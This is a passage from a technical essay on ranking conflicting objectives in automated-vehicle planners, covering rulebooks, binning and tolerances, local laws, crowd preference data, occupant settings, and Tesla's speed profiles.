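A planner therefore has to compare the costs one at a time, approximate the order, or round the costs to whole numbers.

### Rulebooks

A lexicographic order requires someone to rank every objective against every other. A regulator may not want to decide that much, and a rulebook lets the regulator leave some priorities open. Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a preorder on them. In a preorder, one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or the ranking between them can be left unspecified.

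The rulebook then determines an order on trajectories. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *y* breaks more badly than *x* does. *x* is strictly better if it is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are unranked.

Here are the four options for passing the van, with simple scores of 0 or 1 on three rules.

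| Option | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (c) Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (d) Cross it by a wider margin | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that blockage ranks above lane keeping and clearance, which are not ranked against each other. Option (a) is then strictly worse than every other option, because it does worse on the top rule. Options (c) and (d) tie because they score the same on every rule. Option (b) is worse than (c) on clearance but better on lane keeping, and since those two rules are unranked, (b) and (c) are too. The planner may therefore choose any option except waiting.

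If lane keeping ranks above clearance, (b) comes first, (c) and (d) tie for second, and (a) comes last. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, (c) and (d) tie for first, followed by (b) and then (a). Censi and colleagues ran both versions on their test platform, a Renault Zoe. The planned path stayed inside the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did. When every rule has its own rank, as in these two versions, the rulebook's order is lexicographic.

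Real rulebooks are larger. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and they estimate that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200. They expect these to fall into about a dozen priority groups. Because their 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, Chang and colleagues also sort them into groups, seven in all, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort. There are 5,040 ways to rank these groups from first to last.

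Chang and colleagues checked their ranking against a dataset in which people had compared pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority about 81% of the time, close to the median annotator's rate of about 84%. The dataset did not allow them to include progress or comfort, so the test cannot show whether people would put those two groups at the bottom, as the rulebook does.

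### Adding a layer without reversing the ones above

A rulebook usually starts out incomplete. Censi and colleagues identify three operations that developers can use to fill it in:

- Priority refinement adds a priority between two rules that had none. Ranking lane keeping above clearance in the van example was a priority refinement.
- Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights.
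- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below every existing one.

All three operations provably preserve every strict ranking, so if *x* was strictly better than *y* before the change, it remains strictly better afterwards. An operation may still break a tie or rank two trajectories that were unranked before.

If *x* was strictly better than *y* before augmentation, it already broke some rule less badly than *y* did. The new rule ranks below that one, so the old rule outweighs it even if *x* does worse on the new rule. Before priority refinement, each rule on which *x* did worse was already outweighed by a higher rule on which it did better. Those higher rules are still higher after refinement, so *x* is still better than *y*.

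Aggregation makes weighted sums safe to use in a rulebook, because they can only trade off rules that someone has deliberately ranked as equals. The merged score must rise whenever either original score rises, and a weighted maximum doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose one trajectory scores 1 and 0 on two equal rules and another scores 1 and 1. The first is strictly better because its second score is lower, but the larger score is 1 for both, so merging the rules by taking the maximum makes the trajectories tie.

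TORC's controller has this weakness because all the rules in a tier share one violation variable at each moment. The variable only has to cover the worst violation, so a smaller violation of a second rule adds nothing to the penalty. In the published formulas, a car that is already 2 m beyond its permitted distance from the planned route could also exceed the speed limit by up to 2 m/s without increasing the tier's penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues accept the shared variable because it keeps the problem small enough to solve ten times a second.

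The theorem also gives the condition for keeping layers consistent, which is that a new layer cannot overturn anything the layers above have settled if it enters only through these operations. In the version of the van example that ranks blockage first, then lane keeping, then clearance, the manufacturer now adds a single rule at the bottom that combines path length with the passenger's preference. Here (c) adds 1 m to the route and (d) adds 2 m. A passenger nervous about the van's door gives (c) a preference cost of 3 and (d) a preference cost of 0.

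| Option | Extra path | Cost to nervous passenger | Total | Cost to passenger who hates swerving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Cross the line | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (d) Cross it by a wider margin | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The nervous passenger gets (d), and the passenger who hates swerving gets (c). Neither passenger can move (b) out of first place or (a) out of last, even with a preference weight of a million.

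This protection holds only while the definitions of the higher rules stay the same. Wang and colleagues let a passenger's instruction alter the shortest acceptable time to collision. If that threshold belongs to a rule near the top, "hurry up" can make a violation count as compliance, and the ranking will then protect the weakened rule. They had experts review the values that the language model generated, which helps but doesn't limit what a later instruction can change. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some thresholds from data, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, but they rely on separate safety rules that stay fixed at the top.

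Small changes in definition can have large effects. By default, Chang and colleagues test whether the car's whole body is on the correct side of the road. When they tested only the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons, even though every priority stayed the same.

Reordering existing rules also falls outside the theorem. Chang and colleagues propose moving whole groups of rules to suit the situation, so that an ambulance on duty can put progress above road compliance, or a car with weak brakes can give more importance to keeping its distance. These changes may well be sensible, but each reverses an existing priority, so a developer has to check the whole rulebook again.

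### Preferences that never take effect

The bottom rule in the van example combines path length and preference because a separate preference rule below path length would not affect the choice between (c) and (d). Path length would already rank (c) ahead of (d), because (c) is slightly shorter, leaving no tie for the preference to break.

The same thing happens, less visibly, to preferences ranked below a continuous comfort score. Suppose a manufacturer ranks total jerk above the passenger's wishes. Two trajectories will almost never have exactly the same total jerk, so the comfort rule decides nearly every comparison. Razzaq and colleagues describe exact ties between sampled trajectories as "vanishingly" unlikely. Halder and colleagues give the example of two trajectories with costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first is chosen because its first cost is 0.001 lower, although its second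 cost is fifty times higher. The theorem still holds in such a case, but the passenger's settings have no effect, so an interface that offered them would be misleading.

Ties are much more common on rules that have a point of full compliance. Every trajectory that stays under the speed limit scores zero on the speed rule, whether the car drives at 30 or 49 km/h in a 50 zone, so most traffic rules leave plenty of room for lower-priority objectives. An engineer can write comfort rules in the same way. For example, if a rule counts only acceleration above 1.2 m/s², all gentler trajectories tie at zero, and the passenger can choose among them. The drawback is that the rule no longer favors a ride that is smoother than the threshold requires.

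Robustness can produce unwanted ties because it reflects only the worst moment. Two cars that cross a lane boundary by the same distance get the same score, even if one returns to its lane and the other stays across the line. A lower-priority objective would then break the tie, so a passenger's preference for fewer lane changes could keep the car on the wrong side. Halder and colleagues point out this problem in a scene with a broken-down vehicle and fix it by adding a term for how long the violation lasts, weighted to balance duration against distance.

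### Tolerances and fixed bins

Another way to give preferences some influence is to treat nearly equal scores as equal. Suppose a car carrying a passenger in a hurry is approaching a junction and can brake in three ways.

| Braking | Discomfort | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1.00 | 3 s |
| Medium | 1.08 | 2 s |
| Brisk | 1.16 | 1 s |

Comfort ranks above time, but the planner ignores differences in discomfort of up to 0.1. Medium therefore beats gentle, and brisk beats medium, because in each pair the discomfort counts as equal and the winner is faster. But gentle beats brisk, because their discomfort differs by 0.16. The preferences form a cycle, so there is no best option. A planner that goes through the list from one end to the other, keeping the better of each pair, will end with brisk if it starts from gentle and with gentle if it starts from brisk. Two candidates cannot form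 a cycle, so Penlington and colleagues could safely use a tolerance of 0.001 per rule when comparing two planning methods.

Razzaq and colleagues avoid the circle by comparing every trajectory with the most comfortable one available. Their procedure keeps those whose discomfort is within the tolerance of the lowest, then picks the fastest. Here it keeps gentle and medium and chooses medium, whatever order the list is in. However, the result depends on which options are available. If something blocks gentle, medium becomes the most comfortable option, brisk falls within the tolerance, and the planner switches from medium to brisk, even though it would not have chosen gentle.

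With two objectives, this procedure worsens the first by at most its tolerance. With three or more, Razzaq and colleagues show that the error has no limit. Suppose the tolerances are 0.1 on the first cost and 1 on the second, and the candidates have costs of (0, 5, 2) and (0.05, 1, 50). An exact lexicographic order picks the first candidate. With tolerances, both survive the first stage. The second stage then discards the first candidate because its second cost of 5 exceeds the best value, 1, by more than the tolerance. The planner ends with a third cost of 50 instead of 2, and it would make the same choice however large that third cost was.

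Tolerances are also risky for legal rules. If the first cost in that example had measured how far the car crossed a solid line, the planner would have allowed a small violation to improve comfort, which the ranking was supposed to prevent.

Halder and colleagues use fixed bins instead. They divide the range of each violation score into intervals and give each trajectory the number of the interval its score falls in. The lowest bin contains only zero, so full compliance is always kept separate from any violation. The higher bins can reflect how serious the differences are. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might count as the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls in a worse bin. Comparing bin numbers cannot produce a circular ranking, and the result for any two trajectories does not depend on which other trajectories are available.

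In the braking example, suppose one bin runs from just above 0.95 up to 1.10 and the next from there up to 1.25. Gentle and medium share a bin, so the ranking is medium, gentle, brisk. The drawback is that scores of 0.96 and 1.10 count as equal, while 1.10 and 1.11 do not. If the engineer had put the edges at 0.90, 1.05 and 1.20, gentle would have had a bin to itself and won. A small change in the scene or sensor noise can also push a trajectory across an edge and change the car's choice.

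Because the bins are whole numbers, the planner can use a weighted sum after all. Halder and colleagues give each rule its own block of binary digits, with the highest priority at the front. In their scene with the broken-down vehicle, collisions have 1 digit, progress has 3 and lane keeping has 2, so the weights are 32, 4 and 1. A trajectory that avoids a collision but makes poor progress, with bins of 0, 5 and 0, scores 20, while one that collides, with bins of 1, 4 and 0, scores 48. The trajectory that the binned lexicographic order prefers always has the lower total. In this example every collision falls in the same bin, so the planner would treat a scrape and a high-speed crash alike, and a real system would need more bins for that rule.

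Halder and colleagues also measured how far binning departs from the exact lexicographic order, using a simple simulated system with eight ranked rules. In one example with five bins per rule, the binned solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third. Over 10,000 random scenarios, the average error shrank as the total number of bins rose from 8 to 160. They count every departure from the exact order as an error, which is reasonable for rules about collisions or right of way. For comfort, some departure is desirable, because very fine bins leave the passenger's preference with no effect. An engineer would therefore want fine bins for safety and law and coarse ones for comfort.

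Replacing a continuous rule with a binned one erases some strict rankings, so it is not one of the three safe operations. The manufacturer should therefore finalize the bins before adding the layers below. The theorem then applies to every later step, with the binned rule treated like any other.

### Adding a local law

A local law is harder to add than a preference because it usually belongs near the top of the rulebook. Suppose the car moves to a city that forbids passing a stopped vehicle with flashing hazard lights, and the van's are flashing. Under the new rule, waiting scores 0 and the other three options score 1. The existing rulebook ranks blockage first, then lane keeping, then clearance.

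| Where the new rule goes | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| At the bottom | (b), then (c) and (d) tied, then (a) |
| Just below blockage | (b), then (c) and (d) tied, then (a) |
| Above blockage | (a), then (b), then (c) and (d) tied |

Adding the rule in either of the two lower positions preserves every earlier ranking, but the car ignores the law. The car obeys only when the rule is at the top, which reverses three strict rankings because (a) now beats each of the other options. Censi and colleagues conclude that adding a rule anywhere except the bottom can change the order dramatically.

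Leaving the new rule's priority open does not help. If it is unranked against the blockage rule, neither option ranks strictly above the other, because (a) does worse on one rule and (b) does worse on the other. If a developer later merges the two rules with weights, either option could come out ahead.

Censi and colleagues suggest adapting a universal base rulebook to each region by adding rules and priorities. Their theorem guarantees that lower layers cannot override upper ones, so the developer has to build each regional rulebook from the top down. The developer first adds local law to the base, at whatever level the responsible authority decides, and then puts the manufacturer's comfort rules and the passenger's preferences back underneath. This order prevents the passenger from overriding local law, but a badly placed local rule can still reverse rankings set by the base rulebook. Removing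 a rule from near the top, as when a law is repealed, can also reverse rankings.

A developer can at least find the reversals by running the old and new rulebooks on a library of recorded scenes and listing every pair of trajectories whose order has changed. A lawyer can then check whether the legislature intended each change. In this example, the list would include pairs from scenes with broken-down cars, which also flash their hazard lights. A solver that looks for contradictory rules would miss these reversals, because a car can satisfy the new law by waiting behind a broken-down car indefinitely.

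## Deciding which objective gives way

Rulebooks and lexicographic orders keep a ranking of objectives consistent, even if the ranking is bad. Someone still has to decide whether a car may cross a solid line to spare its passenger a jolt, and be able to defend that decision after an accident.

### Setting priorities step by step

A developer can work through five steps:

1. List the conflicts, meaning the situations in which no option satisfies every rule.
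2. Name who bears the cost of each option, including people outside the car.
3. Check whether the law already grants an exception.
4. Rank the conflicting rules.
5. Record the reason for the ranking.

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) proposes a way to find conflicts during development. Developers start with rough, cautious assumptions about what each group of road users cares about. They model typical encounters, giving each participant goals, beliefs and possible actions, and search the model for situations where the goals clash. They then show these situations to the people concerned and revise the model. In one example, a car passes a cyclist at a legal distance, but the cyclist still feels intimidated. Cyclists may explain that spray and noise bother them as well as the narrow gap, which the developers could not have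 learned from the traffic code.

People outside the car often bear the consequences. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a driverless car that stopped across a street on its way to pick up a rider and blocked an ambulance. A police officer had to talk to the company through the car's speaker system, and at least a minute passed before the car drove off. Designers who listed only conflicts involving lane rules and the rider's delay would have missed the people waiting for the ambulance.

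Checking for a legal exception can remove a conflict. If the law lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a broken-down vehicle, the developer should write that exception into the premise of the solid-line rule. Lowering the rule's priority would also let the car pass, but the car could then cross solid lines for other reasons too.

Regulators can test the recorded reason. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues that manufacturers should identify when ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions or the safety of people outside the car, then demonstrate what the car does in each case. Tsipursky also wants limits on what remote staff can authorise and a log of what they authorise. US regulators warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, so these conflicts are common enough to plan for.

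### A fallen rider and a puddle

In Austin, a scooter rider fell from a bike lane into the path of a driverless Waymo car. According to Chang and colleagues, the car swerved into the lane to its left and nearly crossed into the opposing lane. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* reports that the car missed the rider. Waymo's co-CEO published the footage, so the company selected this successful example.

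Ranking the rider's safety above the lane rule is easy to defend because the rider would have been badly hurt without the swerve, while the lane rule mainly protects other traffic and matters less when the next lane is clear. If another car had been there, the swerve would have replaced one collision with another, and braking in the lane might have been better.

Chang and colleagues contrast this with a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the manoeuvre as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. It benefits the passengers by putting oncoming drivers at risk. If the detour takes four seconds and both the Tesla and an oncoming car are travelling at 50 km/h, they cover a combined 111 m in that time. The Tesla would need a clear view of that distance plus a margin.

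A third option is to slow down and drive through the puddle. This takes a few seconds longer but keeps most of the comfort, so the conflict between comfort and law largely disappears. But if the water is deep enough to hide a pothole or lift the tyres off the road, avoiding it is partly a matter of safety. A developer who records the reason for the detour has to say whether it was comfort or safety.

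Teslarati quotes Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president, as saying that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that the company's system learns such value judgements from human driving. Human drivers often avoid puddles sensibly, but a recording of the manoeuvre does not show why it was acceptable.

### The parked van under two orders

The van example is harder because the drawbacks of waiting and passing are closer to equal. Waiting delays the passenger and any traffic behind, while passing puts either the van's driver or oncoming traffic at risk. Suppose the blockage rule again ranks above lane keeping and clearance, and collision avoidance ranks above all three. The developer then has to justify ranking either lane keeping or clearance above the other.

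Ranking lane keeping above clearance suits a place where the law does not let a car cross the line to pass a parked van. The car squeezes past inside its lane, and it should do so at walking pace so that it can stop if the van's door opens. The recorded reason would be that the car can make a small gap less dangerous by going slowly, but it has no authority to cross the line.

Clearance can instead rank above lane keeping, which suits places where the law or the courts excuse a driver who crosses into the opposing lane to pass an obstruction. The car checks that the opposing lane is clear for long enough, then crosses, leaving as wide a margin as the passenger prefers. If another car is coming, collision avoidance rules out crossing until that car has passed.

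Both orders assume that staying blocked is worse than a small breach of either rule. Chang and colleagues put progress near the bottom of their baseline ranking, below road compliance and clearance, so under that order the car would wait behind the van indefinitely. A developer could get a more sensible result by setting the blockage score to zero for the first thirty seconds. The car would wait during that time because waiting breaks no rule. After that, the blockage rule takes effect and the car passes by whichever route the order prefers.

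### Three standards for breaking the law

The strictest standard puts the law above everything except avoiding a collision. Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer, defends it in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He and colleagues at Ford developed it while studying whether the company's policy of always following the law could apply to an automated car. They examined appeal decisions and jury instructions as well as the traffic code, and concluded that drivers owe others a duty of care, which includes obeying traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. A car that crosses a double yellow line into an empty lane to avoid hitting a cyclist may violate the code, but in Gerdes's view it has not broken the law.

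Gerdes rejects the argument that automated cars should speed when drivers around them do, because it has no legal basis. His standard permits the swerve around the scooter rider and forbids the puddle detour. It also forbids crossing the line to pass the van unless local law allows it, because the car can avoid a collision by waiting.

Waiting can cause problems too. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a power outage in San Francisco during which many Waymo cars blocked streets and the company had to suspend service. A stationary car may obstruct other traffic without breaking any rule about lanes or speed.

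A more flexible standard is what a competent and careful human driver would do. The UN's new regulations use a version of it, and it would probably let the car pass the van once the road was clear. But a careful driver is easy to confuse with an ordinary one. KQED's article is about a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the child had left a car in a queue and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind a tall SUV.

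William Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. A simple calculation supports his point about severity. If a car had only 4 m in which to brake at 7 m/s², it would hit the child at about 3 mph if it started at 17 mph, and at almost 19 mph if it started at 25 mph. A car that copied ordinary drivers could therefore be far more dangerous here. A careful driver might have gone slower than 17 mph past a queue of cars dropping off children, so matching a careful driver can require a lower speed than the legal limit.

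The most permissive standard allows small, brief breaches of traffic rules that other road users would accept and that put nobody at real risk, such as crossing a line by half a metre to give a cyclist room. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) mentions a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle through, which is technically illegal but arguably serves the common good.

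| Case | Law, except to avoid a collision | Competent, careful driver | Breaches others would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen scooter rider | Swerve if the next lane is clear | Same | Same |
| Puddle | Slow down | Slow down | Go round if the view is long |
| Parked van | Wait or squeeze past | Cross when clear | Cross when clear |
| Traffic all speeding | Keep to the limit | Keep to the limit | Possibly speed up |

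The last row shows the main weakness of the acceptance standard. Drivers who are speeding would accept another speeding car, but the pedestrian it later hits has no say. The strict standard is a better default because other people can predict what the car will do, and legislators decide the exceptions. Its worst results come from missing exceptions, such as one for passing a stationary obstruction at low speed, and legislators can add those without giving manufacturers general permission to break the law.

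### Scoring a manoeuvre against people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues try to make the acceptance standard measurable. They start with a recorded case where a Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines until a human driver took control and passed. In their simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on an otherwise empty two-lane road with a limit of 30. They consider the reasons of a policymaker who wants the car to respect the lines, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants enough room and does not want a car close behind for long.

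Each person gives a trajectory a score *F* between 0 and 1 at every moment, and the method averages it over the manoeuvre. The total is

*B* × (*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + *w*₃*F*₃),

where the weights *w* add up to one and *B* is a "balance" factor. *B* equals 1 when the three weights are equal and falls to 0 when anyone's weight is zero.

One study compared staying behind a cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. When the driver, cyclist and policymaker had equal weight, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight for the driver also favoured the small gap, more for the cyclist favoured the large gap, and more for the policymaker favoured staying behind.

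The closest pass surprisingly wins when the cyclist's reasons count equally, and the formulas may explain why. The policymaker's score is still 0.50 when the car is 3.5 m over the line, a full lane width. The driver's score falls to 0.14 after ten seconds of following beyond the driver's patience threshold. The formulas therefore give a short delay a lower score than driving entirely on the wrong side of the road. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing, and they say the framework does not endorse the illegal overtake.

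The balance factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number and cannot change which one is chosen. A developer can use it to spot lopsided weights, but it does not stop a car from passing too close to a cyclist. The method is useful for showing who loses from a manoeuvre a planner has already proposed. When used to choose the manoeuvre, it has the usual weakness of a weighted sum, in that gains on some objectives can outweigh a serious loss on another.

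### When a collision is unavoidable

Priorities among collisions are the most contentious. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. They propose one rule against collisions that would be the car's own fault and another against collisions that someone else caused, and they give the first rule priority. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the object.

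They tested this by giving the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². When a single rule covered all collisions and scored them by the car's speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. With the two ranked rules, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

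By those figures, the car would hit the vehicle in its own lane at about 4.1 m/s, and each extra metre of braking distance would lower that by roughly 0.7 m/s. The liability-aware order therefore led to the harder impact. The main objection to this order is that it increases harm to avoid blame. Because the order is lexicographic, there is no limit to how much extra harm it allows. A car following it would end up in a 15 m/s crash caused by someone else rather than a 1 m/s scrape that was its own fault.

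Gerdes gives a better argument for staying in the lane than protecting the manufacturer. If one road user creates a danger, the car should do everything it can to avoid hitting that person without involving anyone who was obeying the law. He adds that nobody can reliably predict the injuries from each possible crash in the time available. This is persuasive when the predicted difference is under 1 m/s, as it probably was in the experiment, but less so when staying in the lane would kill someone and swerving would dent an empty parked car.

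A developer could rank outcomes by serious injury, grouped into coarse bins, and use fault only to choose between outcomes in the same bin. Gerdes would still object if this led the car to injure a bystander because the predicted harm was lower. Censi and colleagues say national or global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers. Developers should also check that the collision is unavoidable. Braking at 7 m/s², which most cars can manage on a dry road, would have stopped the car in this experiment in time, ignoring any delay before braking.

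### What people consider reasonable

The best evidence on how people rank these conflicts comes from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), whose dataset Chang and colleagues used to check their ranking. The researchers simulated 576 ways of driving, many deliberately imperfect, across 92 scenarios. Sixty-five people watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the more reasonable driving. Each had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. They made 40,560 choices over 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

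More than 90% of people chose the same video on 763 pairs of videos, but on 180 pairs the majority was 60% or less.

Helou and colleagues then compared the crowd's preferences with a 14-rule rulebook, which experts had written without seeing the data, and with several models trained on the data. The table shows their results alongside those of Chang and colleagues.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
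|---|---|
| Median annotator | 84.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% |
| Chang and colleagues, with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Chang and colleagues, original rules | 80.9% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% |
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook, with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |

The differences between the methods are about as large as the variation between test splits, so the data do not show whether people think in rankings or in weights. But learning priorities from votes alone can be dangerous. In one pair, the crowd preferred hitting another vehicle to hitting a pedestrian by 29 to 5, yet both the random forest and the logistic regression selected the pedestrian collision. The rulebook could not make that mistake, because it gave avoiding collisions with pedestrians the highest priority.

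Strict ranking failed in a different way. One car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, while another kept to its own side but passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The second car scored better under the rulebook because staying on the correct side ranked above clearance. All 14 annotators preferred the first. This supports putting clearance first in the van example, at least when the car crosses the line only slightly. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a learned threshold, but that would also let the car break the law slightly whenever that was convenient.

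When Chang and colleagues chose the best order for each scenario, keeping safety-critical rules at the top, agreement rose to 86.0%. The other four groups can be ordered in only 24 ways, and each scenario has about 18 pairs, so some of the gain probably comes from fitting the order to the same votes used to score it. Even the best orders did not match 14% of the crowd's preferences, and these remaining errors must come from how the rules measure violations, the strictness of the ranking or noise in the votes.

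In one of the mismatches, several pedestrians walked up close to the car, and under the default rulebook it changed lanes to give them more room. Most annotators wanted the car to keep its course, and Chang and colleagues think this is because the pedestrians were responsible for the lack of space. People may therefore consider fault in ordinary driving too, although this is little evidence of whether they would accept a worse crash to avoid blame.

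These results come from a narrow set of scenarios, with sunny weather, two simple maps, and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The other road users did not react to the car. The annotators could not feel the ride or easily judge speed, and they bore none of the consequences. A developer can use their votes to help set a clearance threshold, but not to decide when a passenger's lateness justifies crossing a line on the road.

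### Priorities that depend on the context

If people's priorities vary from scene to scene, a single ranking will sometimes be wrong. Rakow and colleagues propose setting separate priorities for each operating context during development, an approach they call conflict-sensitive design. Engineers already define an operational design domain, the conditions (such as road type and weather) in which an automated system may drive. Rakow and colleagues add a ranking of goals to this definition and specify when the car must hand a decision to someone else.

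In one highway example, the car may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow, which have no fixed order of priority. It can enter this mode only if it does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. The driver has agreed to a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the trip will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands control to the driver.

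*Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), the researchers' own summary on AIhub, gives a simpler example. Saving fuel may matter less than punctuality on the way to an important meeting and more on a leisure trip, while safety could stay above comfort on both. This is a sensible use of context because passengers can reasonably decide whether fuel or punctuality matters more.

The approach is still a design proposal. A passenger has time to answer a question about arriving late, but nobody could have answered one about the scooter rider before the car reached them, so Rakow and colleagues include a prepared fallback manoeuvre for when no answer comes. They leave open what it means for a car to uphold a value that it sometimes sacrifices. One of their suggestions is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled, which could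 work for emissions but not for stopping at red lights.

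## How much choice to give the occupant

If a passenger puts fuel economy ahead of punctuality, the delay mostly affects that passenger. But a passenger who wants the car to speed or stop in a bus zone is asking for something that endangers or inconveniences other people and may be illegal. A manufacturer therefore has to work out what a setting can affect before deciding how much choice the setting should offer.

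| Setting | Who else it affects | What should limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of acceleration and braking | Hardly anyone | Hard braking stays available |
| Frequency of lane changes | Other drivers, slightly | Lane rules, including any duty to keep right |
| Speed relative to the limit | Pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers | The speed limit |
| Following gap | People in the car ahead | The safe following distance |
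| Where to stop | Bus passengers, cyclists, emergency crews | Places where stopping is legal |

The braking and lane-change settings cannot make a car break the law as long as the rules that override them stay in force. A car set to brake gently must still brake hard if needed to stop at a red light, and one set to change lanes rarely must still move back to the right after overtaking where the law requires it.

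Regulators also limit one aspect of smoothness, since the UN's regulation on assistance systems caps the lateral acceleration that a system may cause. In *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for EU exemptions, Tesla asks for permission to exceed that cap. It argues that its system rarely corners hard, with 55% to 75% fewer events of lateral acceleration of at least 3 m/s² than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

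### Clipping a setting

Clipping a setting means replacing any value outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. For the following gap, the car uses the larger of the occupant's chosen gap and the safe distance. At 20 m/s, a one-second gap is 20 m, but the safe distance is about 40 m under the values used earlier, so the car keeps 40 m.

| Speed | Safe distance | Gap used at a 1 s setting | At 2 s | At 3 s |
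|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 14.1 m | 14.1 m | 20 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40.4 m | 40.4 m | 40.4 m | 60 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 79.1 m | 79.1 m | 79.1 m | 90 m |

The safe following distance is equivalent to a gap of 1.4 seconds at 10 m/s and 2.6 seconds at 30 m/s, so a two-second setting is acceptable in town but too short on a motorway. Removing the one-second option from the menu would therefore not be enough. The car has to recalculate the minimum gap as it drives and lengthen any setting that falls below it. It should also display the gap it is actually keeping, or the occupant will think the setting is broken.

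Clipping limits only the gap the occupant can request. A planner that can trade the gap against travel time may still drive closer than the clipped setting, so the safe distance must also remain a hard constraint on the planner.

Speed works the same way with an upper bound. The car drives at the chosen speed or the legal limit, whichever is lower. Tesla's recent history shows the consequences of setting that bound above the legal limit, or of the car using the wrong limit.

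### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can handle most of a trip. Drivers could once choose how far above the speed limit it would go. According to a columnist at the news site Electrek (2026), version 14 replaced that setting in October 2025 with five fixed profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth drives below the limit. The columnist wanted the old setting back because it let a driver comfortable at 10 km/h over the limit choose exactly that.

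The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, said it was gathering information from Tesla about Mad Max and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic law. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that drivers on social media had described cars in this profile exceeding posted limits. Tesla did not answer the reporter's questions, but it had reposted a description of the profile as weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace" and suiting anyone running late. *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, by the columnist Larry Magid, mentions reports of 85 mph. Magid avoided Mad Max and tried the other four profiles. Only two of the five did not make him worry about safety or a speeding ticket.

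A profile like this is hard to restrict because choosing it turns on several settings at once. Brisk acceleration is harmless within limits, frequent lane changes are mostly harmless, and speeding is illegal. An engineer could keep the brisk acceleration and cap the speed, which would leave a legal profile for people in a hurry.

Basenor's *Tesla FSD and Speed Limits*, a blog post from a car accessories seller, reports that a Tesla vice president confirmed in August 2026 that the adjustable maximum speed is apparently not coming back, and that Tesla is working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead. An inferred speed preference needs the same cap as one the driver selects, and arguably needs it more, because the driver never explicitly asked for it.

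### The wider investigation

NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation of FSD on 7 October 2025. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports fall into two groups.

In the first group, cars went through red lights. NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports, four of which involved injuries. Some cars stopped properly, then drove on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In the second group, cars entered opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.

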